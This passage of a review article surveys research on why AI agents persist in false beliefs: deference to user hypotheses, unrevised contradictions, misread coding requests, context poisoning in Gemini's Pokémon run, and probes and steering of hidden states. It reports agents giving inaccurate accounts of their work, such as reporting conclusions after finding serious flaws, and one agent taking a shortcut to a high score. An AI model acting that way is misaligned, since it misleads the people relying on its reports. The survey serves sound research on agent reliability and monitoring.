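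|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% | 20.5% | 75.5% | 20.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 75.5% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 25.5% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 67.5% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
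| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5% | 80.5% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong at the search stage. When given the wrong hypothesis, Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries and Sol in 68%, compared with about 15% without a hypothesis. The models may simply have typed the name to check it, with no preference for agreeable evidence, since a keyword search for "Maren Corvane" returns documents about Maren Corvane. Sol never stuck to the wrong name after opening a document with the right answer.

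Qwen3-Next usually found the right documents, but it often didn't open them when it had the wrong hypothesis. When such a document appeared in its results, it opened one 39% of the time, compared with 77% when it had no hypothesis.

MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly opened the evidence but still answered wrongly. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 45% of the cases where it had opened a document with the right answer, up from 23% without a hypothesis. The other three Claude models in the table showed no detectable harm. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, from this comparison because too many of its responses were empty.

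In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers told six of the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and all three opened more of the evidence they had been missing. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more of the evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

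The wrong hypothesis came from a user, so some of the harm may come from deference to the user rather than attachment to a first idea. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, which did not reliably reduce accuracy in any model. But the names were invented, so agents had no basis for any particular guess and may never have had a definite idea to defend.

Following a user's suggestion is also often a good policy. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the suggestion was right and fell by 43.5 points when it was wrong. Suggestions would therefore raise its accuracy overall if users were right more than about 59% of the time.

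### Contradictions that agents write down and leave

Agents sometimes explicitly state the evidence against an idea and still keep the idea. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of the runs, along with the links between these elements. Experts reviewed 25 of the labeled runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

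| Share of runs in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| left a contradiction without any revision | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| collected some evidence it never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, so the first row isn't a failure rate. The second row is better evidence of a problem, but it counts only contradictions that are visible in the text, so the low figure for GPT-OSS-120B may mean that it wrote fewer of them down. One passage in the paper's appendix gives different figures, including 47% and 67% for the first two entries in the first row, so the exact rates are uncertain.

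In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and suspected it was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and got a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

Another run involves LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. GPT-4o needed a file describing the forces between silicon atoms. It listed the contents of a folder, mistook the entry "/potentials/SW" for the file, and wrote that path into its script. SW was actually another folder. After three error messages and rewrites, LAMMPS reported that all eight atoms had disappeared from the simulation. The agent suggested that it had heated the material too quickly or hadn't let it settle for long enough,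 and set out to adjust both. The annotation lists six hypotheses in this run, none of which replaced another.

Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a false belief that the agent never revised, but the agent had apparently corrected its path by the time it ran the script that lost the atoms. That script used "/potentials/SW/Si.sw", which leads to a file inside the folder, although the agent had not written that the old path was wrong. Atoms that move too fast can also leave a simulation, so it was reasonable to suspect the heating rate. The agent did keep adding explanations without reviewing the old ones, but a count of stated revisions will miss any belief that an agent corrects silently.

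*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar habit in agents that had to discover simple equations by experiment. They tended to settle early on a hypothesis and read new evidence as support for it. In the games studied in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), however, models corrected 451 of 593 wrong conclusions in their successful runs, about the same share as people did.

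### Continuing from a good or bad start

If an agent's early steps hold it to a wrong idea, replacing them with steps from another run should change how well it performs. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this by starting new runs partway through old ones, some of which had succeeded and some failed. They filled the agent's history with either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but the last one or two, then reran the tool calls so that the environment matched the history. They used tasks on which agents had succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time.

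The results depended on the kind of task. When agents had to build a machine-learning model from a standard recipe, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. Even with nearly all of a failed run in their history, they succeeded at least 40% of the time. When they had to identify a molecule or the metals in a solution, the success rate rose only when they received almost the whole successful run. Adding the last steps of a failed run to their history cut it to 12% or less.

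Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that wrong reasoning strongly anchors the agent. That is plausible, but an agent that takes over a failed run can inherit more than wrong reasoning. In the metals task, each test uses up some of a limited sample, so an agent that takes over near the end may have too little left to find the right answer. Conversely, a successful run that lacks only its last step may already contain the answer.

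Xiao and Yu ran a better-controlled version with their search agents. They put ten steps of either fruitless or unrelated searching into the agent's history, then checked whether its later searches reached the documents on the productive route. Qwen3-Next reached them in 87% of cases after the unrelated searches and in 23.5% after the fruitless ones. For seven other models the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed none. Since the two histories had the same length and format, the content of the failed searches must have caused the drop.

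A separate comparison described the same earlier work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference for any model. This is some evidence against the idea that agents persist because the work is theirs. But the test was not very sensitive, because most models switched to the productive route nearly every time, even after ten fruitless steps.

### Acting without asking for what is missing

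An agent can also go wrong because its instruction leaves something out. The only evidence against its reading is then the gap in the text, and the agent learns the missing fact only if it asks. Besides replacing whole tasks with "xxxx", Liu and colleagues had agents carry out complete tasks from damaged instructions. In ScienceWorld, an agent might have to measure a melting point and choose a red box if it is above 150°C and a green box if it is below. In the damaged version, both are written as "the box".

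The agents could ask a question at any point. If a language model judged that the question concerned the missing requirement, the agent received the full original task. Five models ran 150 episodes in each of three environments under these conditions and asked no questions in 82.2% of them.

That figure overstates the problem, because some of the damaged instructions were still easy to understand. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a question there and still completed 90% of the tasks, compared with 94.7% with full instructions.

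In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84% of the tasks with the full instruction. When information was missing from the instruction, it completed 52% if it could ask questions and 35.3% if it couldn't. When it could ask, it failed in 62 episodes that it had completed with the full instruction, and in 59 of these it asked nothing. In some of the failures that the researchers inspected, it chose a different box than it had with the full instruction, without asking for the sorting rule.

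Chance accounts for some of the 62 failures, since the success rates imply that about 14 episodes succeeded with the damaged instruction and failed with the full one. Asking for the full task does seem to have worked. Sol asked for and received it in 32 episodes, and at most three of those were among the 62 failures.

These results don't show whether Sol noticed the gap. In the "xxxx" experiment, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted without a usable task, it acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear in more than 90% of its responses. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in fewer than 3%. But Sol's visible analysis had a median length of 106 characters, against about 3,000 for DeepSeek, so we can infer little from Sol's low rate about whether it noticed the problem.

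Qwen3.5-Plus filled such a gap in one response. The task read "xxxx", and the last action in the history had selected grey on a page selling curtains. The model wrote that the user's goal was "not explicitly stated", then reasoned that the user probably wanted grey because it had just selected grey, and bought the curtains. This is very close to the mistake in the two-box example, where a model takes its own choice as evidence.

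### Which step of recovery fails

The experiments point to failures at different steps of recovery (arrival, noticing, linking and changing):

| Experiment | Where recovery most likely fails | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated organisms | Linking the evidence to the idea | Models do well when they know what each fault predicts, and badly when they have to work it out |
| Search: GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Qwen3-Next | Arrival | The agent doesn't retrieve the evidence or doesn't open it |
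| Search: MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Linking or changing | The agent opens the evidence and still answers wrongly |
| Scientific tasks | Noticing or linking in most runs, changing in the case of the ester | Agents leave much of their evidence unused, but sometimes state a contradiction and keep the idea |
| Damaged or missing instructions | Changing for DeepSeek, unclear for GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek states that the task is missing and acts anyway |

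The same instruction can therefore help one agent and do nothing for another. Telling Sol to look for opposing evidence addressed its failure to look for any, but MiniMax already had the evidence. An agent diagnosing an organism would need a different instruction, such as one to write down what each possible fault predicts before it runs the next test.

Noticing a result and linking it to the current idea are the hardest steps to tell apart from outside, because an agent that never mentions a result may have overlooked it or may have read it and seen no connection. Wang, Wen and colleagues face the same difficulty with the failed runs where no agent mentioned the contrary evidence. The replay of the organism sessions comes closest to separating the two steps, because the models found the decisive result as soon as they knew what to compare it with.

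## What records of agent runs show

Some developers publish the full logs of their coding agent sessions alongside their code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* uses 20,574 of these logs, from 1,639 software projects, to study how agents and developers come into conflict. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to give agents larger tasks.

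### When developers object

The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and list every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. It often rejected an episode because the agent might have done the missing work outside the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

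GPT-5.4 then classified each episode by form, sometimes under more than one label. The agent broke an explicit rule in 38.3% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%, and misdiagnosed the code or the system in 11.6%.

The agents' misreadings were mostly plausible, and in 44% of the misread requests the developer had left out something important. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Another asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

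Misdiagnoses more often came from acting too early. In one case, a build failed because of warnings in certain files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed an outdated configuration. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors.

These percentages are shares of the episodes, so they don't show how often agents misread requests overall. The researchers counted 0.13 episodes per developer message in editors and 0.05 on the command line. That works out to very roughly four objections to a misread request per hundred developer messages in editors, and one per hundred on the command line.

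In 91% of the episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem. Of the other 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

The 3.0% covers only problems that a developer complained about, so it doesn't show that agents almost never catch their own misreadings. If an agent misreads a request but notices before it replies, the developer has nothing to object to and the researchers have no episode to count. They also miss any misreading that the developer repaired without complaining. When a problem is fixed after a complaint, the agent nearly always makes the fix, following the developer's correction.

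Episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. Misdiagnoses also fell as a share of all episodes, but the share that were misread requests showed no significant trend in editor or command-line sessions. Better knowledge of code may help an agent find a bug, but the agent can't work out from that knowledge alone which kind of pagination a developer has in mind.

### Responses that left the error in place

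An agent is unlikely to miss a developer's objection, but evidence of an error is often a result that nobody points out to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that 68 contained evidence of the error, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68.

The errors usually had a long time to spread before the failure became visible. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two sources, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67% of the run.

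Agents or their harnesses responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Only four of these responses removed any of what the error had left behind, such as a false assumption in the plan, and none removed all of it. As in the loops described earlier, a new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption.

The data company Surge AI published a detailed example of this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fix a bug that made astropy, a Python library for astronomy, ignore the user's number formats when saving a table as a web page. The terminal showed only the beginning and end of a long file, with a warning that the middle was missing. Gemini filled the gap with a class that didn't exist, "BaseWriter", and based its fix on that class.

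When Gemini tested its fix, it got an error because a function had received two arguments but could take only one. Gemini wrote, "Could it be that self.data is not what I think it is?" This was the right question, but Gemini never went back to study the code properly. It kept changing its editing commands, insisted that the logic of its fix was sound, and gave up after 39 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 also invented relationships between classes on this task, but it investigated again after the first errors and found the correct two-line fix.

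Going back to an earlier point in a run doesn't help if the plan was already wrong by then. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged, without rerunning any agents to check, that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

### How the choice of runs affects the percentages

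The 95 runs come from two public collections of failures by multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The researchers left out seven very long records. They picked 20 runs of varied length for a pilot, then worked through the rest in batches until their budget ran out. The sample wasn't random, although the runs from the main collection were about as long as is typical for that collection.

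More importantly, the sample leaves out every run in which an agent recovered and succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it, and that agents act on the evidence in 500 of them. If 30 of those 500 runs fail, along with 270 of the other 500, agents acted on the evidence in only 10% of the failed runs. That is close to the 7 in 68 that Wang, Wen and colleagues found, even though agents in this example act on the evidence half the time.

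Some agents also had no chance to finish recovering. In 55% of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter blocked the coordinating agent and the harness supplied its own final answer.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by coding agents, with seven models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed run. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error, so a study that samples only failures would miss many recoveries.

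Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This gap is not strong evidence that responding makes the difference, because the counting method favours the successful runs. In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses that came before the point after which they saw no recovery. Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, while the first visible sign typically came at about step 16. Successful runs have no such point, so a response at any step counted.

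One example shows how late the first sign of an early mistake can come. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and saw its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

Agents often notice that something is wrong but misjudge what it is. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs continued for a median of 21 steps after recovery was no longer likely, and they accounted for 39% of all steps wasted this way.

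An agent can also identify the right problem and do nothing about it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried out a research project and then reviewed their own report. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw and reported its conclusion anyway. One agent recognised that its baseline was broken. A one-line change would have fixed the baseline, but the agent still opened its abstract with the claim that depended on it.

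This sample covers every run, not just failures, so the choice of runs doesn't explain the high figure. The required review probably explains why these agents mentioned problems that the agents in the 95 failed runs mostly passed over. Another agent assigned the labels, though, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in this group of labels than in the rest because assigning them requires judging the agent's thinking.

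### Misread requirements and misread code

When a coding agent fails, it may have misunderstood the request or the existing code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They ran four open models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes, and had a language model extract 76,537 checkable claims from the agents' reasoning. An agent then checked each claim against the task description, the original code and the documentation. It found that 13.5% of the claims about the existing code were false, compared with 5.5% of those about the requirements.

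Most false claims did no harm, because the agent corrected them later or its patch (the change it submitted) didn't depend on them. The researchers therefore worked backwards from the 188 failed patches. They wrote a repair for each one and searched the agent's reasoning for false claims that could have led to the defects. They found at least one in 127 patches, and 182 in total:

| Subject of the false claim | Number | Share |
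|---|---|---|
| How the existing code works | 69 | 37.9% |
| What the task requires | 61 | 33.5% |
| Whether a proposed fix would work | 50 | 27.5% |
| Where the code falls short of the requirements | 2 | 1.1% |

Misread requirements contributed to at most 61 of the 188 failed patches, or about a third. False claims about requirements were much rarer than false claims about code, but the published rates imply that each one was roughly three times as likely to be linked to a defect.

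Few of these errors seem to have been wrong framings of the whole task. In a sample of false claims about requirements that the researchers checked, two-thirds applied a requirement to too many or too few cases. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users. It considered whether capital letters should matter and decided, "Probably exact." But the forum software converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The agent understood the task but guessed wrong about a detail it could have checked.

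The agents could usually repair a defect once someone told them what they had got wrong. The researchers replayed each failed run up to the moment before submission and sent a message correcting one false claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays, though this solved the whole task in only 21, partly because other defects remained. The researchers didn't report a comparison in which the message merely asked the agent to check its work, so the result doesn't show whether a general reminder would have led the agents to find the mistakes themselves.

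Misread requests make up a different share of the problems in each set of records:

| Source | What it counts | Misread or neglected request | Misread code or situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Episodes in which a developer objected | 27.0% | 11.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The decisive error in a failed run | 14.9% | 30.7%, including some false assumptions about the task |
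| Wang, Huang and colleagues | False claims linked to a defect | 33.5% | 37.9% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the differences make sense. Developers know what they wanted, so they readily notice when an agent misreads a request, but the agent's wrong beliefs about the code may never come up in conversation. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro describe the required behaviour in detail, so agents are less likely to misread it.

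A misread request is also hard to spot without knowing what the request was. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge from the beginnings of runs whether each had already gone irrecoverably wrong. It detected 3% of the cases caused by a neglected requirement when given only the task's name, and 22% when also given the main requirements.

### Gemini's search for the tea

A false belief can last much longer when an agent writes it into its own notes. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In later remakes, the guard wants Tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini several times became convinced that it needed the Tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying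 to give it to the guard.

The agent remembered the remakes accurately but applied that memory to the wrong game, even though its prompt identified the game as Pokémon Blue. But nothing in the game would have shown that the Tea didn't exist, and failing to find an item in one place is weak evidence that it isn't in the game.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent is 90% sure the Tea exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching ten of them without finding it, the agent should still be 82% sure it exists. After 19, it should be only 31% sure. The agent can work this out only if it remembers where it has looked.

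The harness made that difficult. Every 100 turns it replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals. If "find the Tea" stays on the list while the failed searches drop out of the summary, the agent may restart the search as confident as it was at first. If the summary also mentions the Tea, the agent reads the same mistake in two places and may take the repetition as confirmation.

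Google's team uses the term "context poisoning" for when false statements about the game spread through the agent's goals and summaries. The team found that these statements could take a very long time to undo and could keep the agent pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, the agent treated walking into a house and out again as a possible way to make a guard move.

The harness included a critic, a second copy of Gemini that read the same context every 25 turns, assessed the play and tried to point out false beliefs. Google's team reports that the critic and the goal list were both sources of the fixations. This is unsurprising, since the critic had the same knowledge of the remakes and read the same notes as the first copy.

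The prompt for a second run instructed Gemini to act as a completely new player and disregard its knowledge of the game's events and item locations. The agent then avoided several of the false beliefs that came from other versions of the game. But the change may also have hurt its play in a few critical places, because much of that knowledge was correct.

The same agent could change its approach when the game gave it clear feedback. On a sloping road, it got stuck on a square because the harness couldn't press the buttons fast enough to escape. It tried walking out, using an escape rope and digging, and each attempt visibly failed. After four hours, it thought of flying to another town. Here its goal was right and it needed only a new plan, whereas with the Tea it had to give up the goal.

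This case is from 2025, and later models play much better. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race the harness's developer ran between the two models in another Pokémon game. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and defeated the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges. These results don't show that the newer model formed fewer false beliefs or dropped them sooner, because better planning and navigation would also have helped it win.

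### Why records don't show the cause

At least four things could have kept Gemini looking for the Tea: its knowledge of the remakes, its list of goals, the loss of old observations and the critic's advice. All four were present in the same run, so the record can't show how much each contributed. Finding out would require changing one and leaving the others alone, as the replay experiments described earlier tried to do.

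*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that learn a game by writing notes. One agent had falsely written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The researchers copied the agent and erased every mention of this belief from the copy's notes. The copy built significantly taller towers, which shows that the belief had been holding the agent back. When the researchers erased a useful technique from another agent's notes, that agent became worse at building towers.

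Without such a test, it is easy to mistake a description of a failure for an explanation. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute persistent false assumptions in long runs to confirmation bias, in which the agent treats intermediate results as support for what it already assumes. They may well be right, but an agent that never connected those results with its assumption would often leave the same record, and it would need a different remedy.

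When a coding session contained a conflict, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. A mistake in one session might cause another in the next through the files it leaves behind. But differences in how hard projects are and how vague developers' instructions are would produce the same pattern even if no session affected the next.

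People reading the same record also disagree about causes. In the study of coding sessions, two researchers chose the same cause for 65% of the episodes they both labelled, and GPT-5.4 marked the cause as impossible to determine in 27% of all episodes. The step where an error begins also depends on the definition. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest departure that led to the failure, while earlier annotators had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two steps were at most one apart in only 59% of 88 runs.

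An agent's own explanation doesn't always show whether it misunderstood its task. One agent studied by Fei and colleagues had to learn from data how to solve a type of equation. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution to one example, so the agent copied that formula into its program and never read the data. It openly stated in its reasoning where the formula came from. It may have misread the task as "find the solution", or it may have understood the task and taken a shortcut to a high score, and both explanations fit what it wrote and did.

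## Measurements inside the model

When an agent's written record is ambiguous, researchers working with open models can also examine the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. They might find that the agent settled on an answer before stating it, or that it is less certain than its text suggests.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The hidden state at the latest token can include information from all the earlier text, so it is a rough summary of the run so far.

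Researchers often compare two snapshots by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

### Ten runs of the same question

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, used this measure to ask whether an agent has settled. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 70B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which many questions require facts from several documents. The researchers ran each question ten times, with some randomness, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the agent's output at each step. They then averaged the similarity over all 45 pairs of runs:

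$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i, h_j)$$

Here h is the hidden state of one run at a given step. The researchers compared this figure with how much the ten runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Runs of 12 and 13 steps count as stable, while runs of 5 and 25 steps count as variable.

At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states tended to have more consistent run lengths (the correlation between similarity and variability was −0.35). Two other models showed the same tendency, and Llama showed a stronger one (−0.83) on a second test.

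Runs that read the same documents will probably have similar hidden states and also behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63 compared with −0.35. Squaring these correlations shows that the text accounts for about 40% of the variation in stability and the hidden states for about 12%. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full retrieved text, the correlation with hidden states fell to 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. The June abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* reported the −0.35 correlation without this explanation.

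The correlation was also near zero on hard questions (−0.02). It came from the easy questions, which had yes/no answers and probably gave the agent less reason to revise anything.

### Settled on a right or wrong answer

The measure apparently can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for reframing. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The average similarity was 0.903 for one group and 0.932 for the other, and the groups overlapped so much that the difference could be due to chance. High similarity therefore shows that the agent has settled on an answer, but not whether that answer is wrong. This makes sense because ten runs that read the same misleading document can converge as easily as ten that read a helpful one.

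The scoring may have made the two groups look more alike than they were. Overall accuracy here was 70% under a rule that looked for the expected wording. In the paper's later experiment, also on 100 HotpotQA questions, the ordinary agent scored 92% under a more lenient rule and got only four questions consistently wrong. Some of the 21 "wrong" answers may therefore have been right answers in different words.

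The method also can't detect an agent changing its mind within a single run, since it only compares runs with each other. The paper calls commitment premature when an agent settles before it has gathered or used evidence that would have changed its course, and acknowledges that this was never directly observed.

### Telling the agent to commit

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle by telling it, after step 3, to commit to a specific strategy and not to "change strategies or start over". For comparison, they added either a filler message of the same length, which told the agent to carry on as normal, or no message.

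| | Nothing added | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Similarity of hidden states at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler, but it didn't make the agent more accurate. More than half of that reduction occurred because runs with the filler varied more than ordinary runs. Compared with ordinary runs, the reduction was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

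The four questions that the ordinary agent consistently got wrong stayed consistently wrong. The paper advises against using the prompt in general, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

The filler column also shows a weakness of the measure. Hidden states became more similar while behaviour became, if anything, more variable. Adding the same message to all ten runs may be enough to make their hidden states more alike.

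### When a single run makes up its mind

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed single decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid, collect a key and open a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, each time forcing it to choose a move and recording the probability of each option.

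In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A monitor couldn't directly use the point where the preference settles, because identifying it requires knowing that the preference won't change again.

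Some patterns of hidden states were more common when the model's preferred move changed. But the same patterns appeared whether the model switched from a good move to a bad one or the reverse. They may show that the model is revising its choice, but they don't show whether the new choice is better.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its hidden states. On general-knowledge questions, the probes predicted the answer well almost from the start of the reasoning, long before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes improved only gradually, so the reasoning seems to have helped the model reach its answer. The model backtracked mostly in responses where the probes' predictions also showed large shifts.

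Much of the rechecking visible in a model's reasoning produces no new answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average.

The same researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separates high from low stated confidence. Pushing the states towards high confidence after a proposed answer reduced the number of later proposals by about four, and pushing them towards low confidence increased it by nearly five. Accuracy fell little or not at all. An agent that often rechecks its work may therefore lack confidence without being any closer to a different answer.

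### Signals that an answer is wrong

Some internal signals carry information about errors, unlike similarity between runs. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge its answers and then answer again. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, before the model processed the request to judge it.

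The probe predicted very well which wrong answers the model would reject. Its AUROC was 0.96, so it would rank a randomly chosen rejected answer above a randomly chosen accepted one 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and other outputs scored 0.72. The probe scored only 0.61 when predicting which changed answers would be right.

The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and the verdict was often mistaken. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. Since about three-quarters of its answers were right, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. A monitor that reproduced these verdicts would raise few false alarms but miss two-thirds of the errors.

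Even a good internal signal doesn't guarantee a correction. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) tested ways to correct models that had missed hazards in descriptions of medical cases. The models' hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but one method that altered these states corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

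### The conversational-role direction

Tsui altered hidden states to investigate the self-correction blind spot. For each school maths problem, he recorded the hidden state at the last token of the error, once in the model's own response and once in the user's message, and averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{own response}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. When the error was in the model's own response, he subtracted a multiple of d from the hidden state at that token, in one layer. This moves the state towards what it would have been if the user had made the error, while the text stays the same. As a control, he used a random direction of equal size. The table shows how often two models reached the right answer when he subtracted three times d:

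| Model and problems | No change | Role direction | Random direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
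| Qwen2.5 7B, harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

The role direction beat the random one in every case except Qwen on trivial problems, where the difference could be due to chance. Tsui computed the direction on school maths alone, so its success on the other problems suggests it isn't specific to one kind of task. On school maths, the change closed 38% of the gap between the two positions for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

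A stronger change doesn't always improve scores. Subtracting five times d raised Qwen's score on school maths to 60.8% but cut Llama's score on trivial problems to 27.3%. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

Adding "Wait" also improves correction, but it hardly moves the hidden states along this direction. Its average effect was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 times d in Llama and 0.01 times d in Qwen, so the two methods seem to work through largely separate mechanisms.

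Tsui found the direction in only two model families, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not exist in the same form in larger models. Like the original blind-spot test, the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears, and it can't measure false reversals.

### Traces of a misleading reply

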